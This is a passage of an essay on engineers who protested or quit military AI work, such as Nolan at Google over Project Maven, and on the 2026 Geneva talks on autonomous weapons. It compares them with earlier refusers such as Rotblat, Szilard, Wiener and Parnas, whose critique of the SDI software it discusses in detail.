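The campaign Nolan joined wanted a treaty. From 16 November 2026, the members of the CCW, the UN weapons convention that works by consensus, met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating one. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A protocol is a binding treaty attached to the convention, like the existing one on blinding lasers.

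By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention has 128 members, so if all 98 belong to it, they make up about three quarters. That would be enough to win a vote, but the convention does not decide by vote.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and states spent the rest of the week on wording. Løvold (2026) describes the final changes to the text in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By Thursday evening, somebody had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday night, the majority gave up the protocol in stages, hoping to keep Russia and the United States on board. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument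 that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, both had been removed and states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

States that negotiate a protocol have accepted that the result will be law, even if they later fail to agree on it, whereas an instrument could be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines. Whether this one will be binding has been left to a later meeting, where any single member can again block agreement. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel alongside the United States and Russia as an opponent of the stronger text.

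Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had sent no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind, which delegates suspected was a tactic. The underlying argument, which Russia and the United States have both made for years, is that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Some of the drafts reflected this view, with language about clarifying or codifying current law and adding new rules only "where necessary". The argument has some merit, since the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers applies to every weapon. But current law does not specify how much time or information a person must have before approving a strike, and Nolan and the campaign wanted to fill that gap.

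Governments and campaigners disagreed about the result. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, calling it "a significant step forward". Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk. The Swiss have a point, since states now have a mandate to draft something. But the text lost its content in a single night, so it is difficult to see why the same states would accept binding rules by 2028.

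Løvold concludes that states which want rules on autonomous weapons will have to pursue them outside the CCW. A group of governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, when CCW members could not agree on a ban, and others later did the same for cluster munitions. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, so it would have to work mainly through stigma, as Nolan expected.

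The Google protest deserves little credit for the positions of the 98 states. The talks began in 2014, three years before Maven, and no evidence links any government's position to the protest. The protest did give the campaign a few witnesses, including Nolan, who could explain to diplomats how engineers build this kind of software and how it fails.

### Autonomous weapons already in use

Van Rooijen also said that militaries were already deploying "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle". The use of decision-support systems such as Maven in war is well documented, as is the use of older weapons that select targets within narrow limits, such as shipboard guns that defend against missiles. There is little public evidence about the use of newer weapons that find and attack people or vehicles without a specific human command.

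In the best-known case, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone, against retreating fighters the year before. The panel wrote that operators had programmed the drones to attack without a data connection. It did not establish that any drone had chosen its own target or killed anybody. In Ukraine, some drones can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link, but a pilot has usually picked the target first.

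The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan said that models like Gemini were still too slow and too large to run on these drones, and worried more about the precedent that the contracts set for later systems. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 suggests that later systems are coming. It includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to The Next Web, although the money has only been requested and not every autonomous vehicle is a weapon.

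### O'Sullivan, Turner and Liguori

Liz O'Sullivan's case is the closest to Nolan's. Her employer, Clarifai, was also a Maven contractor, and early in 2019 she asked its chief executive, Matt Zeiler, to promise that the company would not work on autonomous weapons. Zeiler told staff that Clarifai's technology would probably contribute to such weapons one day. O'Sullivan resigned and, like Nolan, joined ICRAC. Nolan had objected to the surveillance as well as the strikes, whereas O'Sullivan left over weapons Clarifai might build later. Clarifai, a small company, never made the promise, and O'Sullivan had little bargaining power without thousands of colleagues behind her.

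Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to get around that problem. In January 2026, after federal officers had shot two people dead, he began campaigning over Google's cloud contracts for US immigration enforcement, and he soon widened the campaign to the Pentagon negotiations. Turner reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers left, but could not easily replace a few stars. So he focused on one of them, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who in 2018 had signed a public pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

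About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean. At Turner's request, Dean also signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and the New York Times reported that Google employees' part in the brief had added to officials' doubts about the company. Turner then spent vacation days writing a 25-page framework for government contracts. It would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control but allowed uses such as missile defence. A review body under the chief scientist would have told AI staff each year about any cases in which executives had overridden its advice. Turner discussed the framework with Dean over lunch, but Dean did not take up the idea of heading the body. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. By Turner's account they never did, and Google signed.

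Turner left because the agreement had no binding limits. His account gives only his side, and he does not disclose what Dean told him at lunch. Dean left Google in August 2026. Turner welcomed the departure as honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reports that Dean was leaving to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research. That is enough to explain his exit, so it is poor evidence that the campaign worked.

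Others also left Google over the agreement, including René Mayrhofer, its director of Android platform security, who resigned in June with a note titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass", according to Business Today (2026). In May, DeepMind's staff in Britain had started trying to form a union, which would be the first at a leading AI laboratory (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

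Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, used AI to route electricity more efficiently, work much further from war than Nolan's data centres. She came to call the job "building the nice face of the devil". Nolan had argued that shared infrastructure made her a contributor to military work, whereas Liguori objected partly because her team's good works helped Google look benign while it supplied Israel through Nimbus.

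When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues asking to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. A senior manager refused. She began posting news articles in internal channels, and told Breese that those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against aggressive language. She also signed the April letter to Pichai. The day after the Pentagon agreement became public, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, and she formally resigned on 20 October 2026.

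Her objections had by then grown beyond military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society". Neither contract changed after she left. But she had spoken publicly despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google, and in early November a Google executive told staff in Britain that the company would not enforce that clause against people who criticise it after leaving.

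## Earlier scientists who refused weapons work, and how Nolan compares

### Rotblat, Szilard and Wiener

Scientists had quit weapons projects, petitioned against them and refused to help with them long before Google had a military contract. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at the end of 1944. He had joined because he feared that Germany would get a bomb first. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who led the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. He explained in remarks reprinted in *Joseph Rotblat* that he could not rule out Germany finding a short cut to a bomb. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave.

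*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", describes what happened next. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that agents had invented conversations recorded in it, and the chief conceded the file was worthless. He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The cover story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

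Because Rotblat stayed silent, his departure could hardly persuade anyone else. In *Retrospective*, Holdren called him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had no scruples about the work. Those who did most often told him they stayed out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. After the war, Rotblat moved into medical physics, and his campaigning with the philosopher Bertrand Russell led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discuss nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

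Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, stayed in the project and protested. On 4 July 1945 he sent colleagues a draft petition to President Truman. In *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he told them it rested on "purely moral considerations". He wrote that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that the bomb's makers would have far less excuse for keeping quiet. Szilard and 69 others signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), on 17 July. They asked Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had still refused to surrender.

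Mitchell writes in *The First Nuclear Protest* that Groves had meanwhile asked Churchill's science adviser how to combat Szilard, whom the FBI was already following. Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to *Szilard Petition*. Afterwards, many of the Manhattan Project's scientists formed groups that merged into the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of nuclear energy.

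Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had worked on automatic aiming for anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles, he refused, and the Atlantic Monthly printed his letter as "A Scientist Rebels". Wiener (1947) cited the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a reason to stop sharing such work freely. He admitted that the paper belonged to a government organisation and that the researcher could ask for it there. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in an American Trotskyist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility".

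In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener wrote that scientists could not suppress the new technology of automatic control, because if they tried, the most irresponsible engineers would develop it instead. He put what little hope he had in helping the public understand the technology.

### Why Parnas would not trust the SDI software

David Parnas is the closest precedent for Nolan's technical case, because he too was a software engineer arguing about software. In 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was meant to link sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, to defend against a Soviet attack. Battle-management software would track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets. The Pentagon paid Parnas $1,000 a day to serve on a panel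 of nine experts advising on the computing.

Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985, after one meeting. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported that he had helped write the software for a Navy attack aircraft and remained a consultant to the Navy. This background meant that critics could not easily dismiss him as a pacifist or an outsider.

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays Parnas had sent with his resignation. He began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. A bridge bends slightly more under slightly more weight, so testing a few loads reveals a lot about how it behaves under the loads in between. Software has an enormous number of states, and a tiny change in input can produce a completely different result. Programmers therefore make software reliable mainly by using it,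 finding the errors and fixing them. The Navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter to do this, and programmers left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

SDI would rule out that method. The Soviets would choose the characteristics of their warheads and decoys, and could change some of them on the day of the attack, so the programmers could not know exactly what the software had to recognise. The software would have to run on a network that the enemy was trying to destroy. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and the war might last only 30 minutes, leaving no time to repair it.

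Parnas argued that nobody could have good reason to trust the SDI software beforehand, though he did not claim it was certain to fail. Without that trust, he wrote in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), the United States could not give up nuclear deterrence, so SDI would miss Reagan's goal even if the code happened to be sound.

He also examined the proposed remedies. Artificial intelligence then consisted largely of hand-written rules, and programmers added more whenever they met a case the existing rules didn't cover. He trusted such programs even less than ordinary ones. Mathematical proof could show only that a program matched its specification, and nobody could write a specification for SDI that they had reason to trust.

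John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, complained in a 1985 letter that the critics were "speaking beyond their competence". He objected in his draft *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. He was right, and proof has since advanced much further than Parnas expected. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines, while the seL4 proof of 2009 covered several thousand. But better proof methods do not help anyone predict which decoys an enemy will use.

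### The Eastport group's reply

The remaining members of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, met for 17 days that summer and reached the opposite conclusion. They wrote in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that industry could develop the necessary hardware and software within several years if the Pentagon changed the design of the whole system. Contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and left the software for later. The group wanted designers to start with the software and simplify it by letting groups of satellites fight mostly on their own. Tight coordination would stop two satellites from shooting at the same warhead, but it improved performance by only about 20% and made the system much harder to test.

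They conceded that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, but argued that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can estimate how a whole force will perform, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's. The same reasoning might apply to a defence made of loosely connected parts. The group added that engineers could run many simulated battles and keep testing the deployed system by feeding simulated data through it.

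This is a good answer to the problem of size but a weaker one to the problem of an adversary. Suppose a defence has 100 battle groups, each with a one-in-five chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than half fail is less than one in a billion. But if all 100 run the same code, and the Soviets deploy a decoy that the code mistakes for a warhead, all 100 could fail together. Simulation would catch this only if somebody had thought of the decoy. Parnas had already written that software designed to tolerate failures worked only where the failures were unlikely and independent.

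The two sides also set different standards of success. Parnas took Reagan at his word and asked whether the country could rely on the shield instead of deterrence. The Eastport group did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought a later one could be good enough to leave Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. A much less reliable system could do that. In *Star Wars Software* (1986), Cohen and Seitz, two members of the group, answered Parnas and another critic by saying their remit had been technical and they had not been asked to propose national policy. Their answer left open how much reliability the country needed, which was Parnas's question.

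Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group critical of military computing, held a debate between the two sides at MIT in 1985. When Danny Cohen cited the space shuttle as a complex system that worked, Parnas replied that NASA can delay a launch but a president can't call Moscow to delay a nuclear war. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a guide to teaching the debate, judged that Charles Seitz had not refuted Parnas. Seitz had argued that engineers could build the system but hadn't really explained how they could test that it met its requirements. Bowyer thought the case less clear for defences against a handful of missiles from a small state, since designers could then add a lot of spare capacity.

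In the budget for 1986, Congress ordered a study of SDI's feasibility, including an analysis of the software. Parnas and Seitz both advised on the study. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) called dependable software "a formidable challenge" because it was so hard to test realistically. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, disputed those findings. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described. But the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and the orbiting weapons had severe problems of their own, so it is impossible to say how much Parnas's resignation mattered.

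### Where Nolan and Parnas differ

Nolan and Parnas make very similar arguments. Both start from the number of states software can be in, point out that an enemy will try to deceive it, and doubt that anyone can step in quickly enough when it goes wrong. There is no sign that Nolan drew on Parnas, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two.

Parnas had a stronger case than Nolan on testing. SDI would have had to work the first time, whereas an army can use an autonomous drone every day, study its failures and change the code before the next mission. Developers can also check a drone's software against human judgement of what a tank looks like, but Parnas doubted that any human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. So his argument does not show that autonomous weapons can never become dependable. It applies best when a weapon is new to battle or an enemy changes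 tactics faster than the developers can respond. The failures an army learned from would also harm civilians, which matters more to Nolan's case than to Parnas's.

The larger difference between Parnas and Nolan is over the purpose of the work. In 1986 Parnas called Reagan's goal "laudable", and he had resigned without objecting to weapons in general. A convincing way to test the software would have answered his 1985 objection, but not Nolan's objection to Maven, which was to mass surveillance and to killing people more efficiently. If Maven's software tracked people more accurately, the surveillance she described would become more intrusive.

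Parnas's moral position had broadened by the time of his magazine interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987). He called nuclear weapons immoral and wanted no more contracts with the US military, though to his surprise he had not lost his existing ones by speaking out. Yet he still approved of more precise weapons that could hit armed forces without harming others. Nolan distrusts advocates' promises that autonomous weapons will offer this precision.

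### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways members can respond when an organisation is going wrong. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. The five cases combine exit and voice differently.

| Person | What they knew | When they acted | Grounds | Protest or exit | Organisation | What changed |
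|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat | Germany had given up its bomb project | Late 1944 | Moral | Exit, with orders not to explain | Pugwash conferences | The bomb project continued |
| Szilard | The bomb was nearly ready for use on Japan | July 1945 | Moral | Internal petition | Federation of American Scientists, with many others | Nothing before Hiroshima |
| Wiener | His wartime paper could help missile designers | Letter printed in 1947 | Moral | Public refusal from outside | None | The government could still supply the paper |
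| Parnas | Nobody could test the software realistically | June 1985 | Technical, later also moral | Exit, with published reasons | None of his own | The software dispute became public; SDI research continued |
| Nolan | Google planned classified data centres for Maven | Late 2017 to June 2018 | Moral, later also technical | Internal protest, then exit | TechWontBuildIt Dublin; she joined ICRAC | Google had decided to drop Maven before she left |

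Hirschman also noticed that some people who leave still care what the organisation does, because its actions affect everyone. They choose between voice from inside and voice from outside. Nolan objected first from inside Google and then from outside. Rotblat had to give up public voice as a condition of his exit, and was free to campaign only later. Parnas made his exit a form of voice by attaching essays to his resignation. He kept his Navy work and left only the project he thought was misleading the public.

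Hirschman also argued that voice works better when managers fear exit, and Google's engineers had much more of this leverage than Szilard did. Google competed with other companies for skilled staff, so about a dozen resignations and thousands of signatures carried an implied threat of more departures. Szilard's co-signers worked under wartime secrecy for a government that had almost finished the bomb.

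The comparison between Nolan and the earlier scientists is also weakest here. Szilard helped start the bomb project and Parnas was among the best-known people in his field, so people would listen to either of them individually. Nolan had invented nothing that Maven depended on. She was one of many engineers who could run large systems, and her influence inside Google came mostly from acting with colleagues. Rotblat is a closer match, since the bomb project also managed without him. But Nolan risked much less than he did, because Google could not have the FBI follow her and she could look for work elsewhere.

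### Whether Nolan was a whistleblower

Nolan appeared on Mozilla's podcast IRL in *The Tech We Won't Build* (2022), whose show notes include the question of when tech workers should "blow the whistle". In the usual sense, a whistleblower discloses wrongdoing that an organisation has hidden. Bowyer gives the clear example of Nira Schwartz, who alleged that the missile-defence contractor TRW knew its software was far worse at telling warheads from decoys than it had reported to the government. Investigators could check that claim against test results.

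In Nolan's case, Gizmodo had revealed Google's part in Maven before she resigned, and the press reported the dispute over the air gap that June. She later added details, most notably the proposed click-on-a-house interface, but there is no public evidence that she leaked documents or exposed a crime. Some scholars define a whistleblower more broadly, as any employee who reports immoral practices to somebody able to act. Her complaints to senior staff might fit that definition, but it would also cover most of the people who signed the letter. She is more accurately called a conscientious resigner, someone who leaves rather than take part in the work and then explains why.

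Parnas is a borderline case of whistleblowing. He said the public was being misled, but he based this on his professional judgement rather than on secret documents. Bowyer leaves students to decide whether Parnas was right to resign and "blow the whistle".

### Whether resigning achieves anything

The obvious objection to resigning is that the employer will hire someone else. If Google had needed three months to replace Nolan, it would have lost three months of one engineer's work, plus any knowledge her successor lacked. Her replacement might also have had fewer scruples, as Wiener feared. Parnas raised a stronger objection in 1987, when he agreed with Einstein that refusing to work on weapons may sometimes leave the world to its worst enemies. He therefore would not rule out doing weapons work in future.

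Employees who stay can also take action that they couldn't take after resigning. Google's "Group of Nine" jointly refused to build the air-gap feature while still working there, and that affected the project more directly than any single resignation could.

Nolan answered in the Internet Health Report interview that she could at least stop contributing and speak out from outside Google. This does not rebut the objection, since a replacement would do the same work and the drones would still fly. Her reason concerned what she herself was willing to be part of, and such a reason can be good even when others will do the work, just as someone has good reason to refuse to drive a getaway car even if the robbers can easily find another driver.

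Speaking out publicly can affect results, but it depends on other people. In an interview with Stop Killer Robots, Nolan took her example from Ireland rather than from the history of physics. Savita Halappanavar died in 2012 after an Irish hospital refused her an abortion during a miscarriage, and her family spoke out. Irish voters repealed the constitutional ban on abortion in May 2018, a few weeks before Nolan left Google. Nolan credited the family with changing the course of Irish history, and added that everyone who marches, donates or knocks on doors matters too. On this view, a resignation is one small contribution to a campaign, and achieving little alone doesn't count against it.

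The timing also weakens the objection in her case. If she had left in late 2017, the protest would have lost a technical lead who knew about the data centres and was complaining to senior staff. She stayed until the protesters had won what they were likely to win on Maven. By leaving then, she gave up influence over later decisions. She was not there to object when Google signed the Nimbus contract with Israel in 2021, though the employees who did object have not stopped it.
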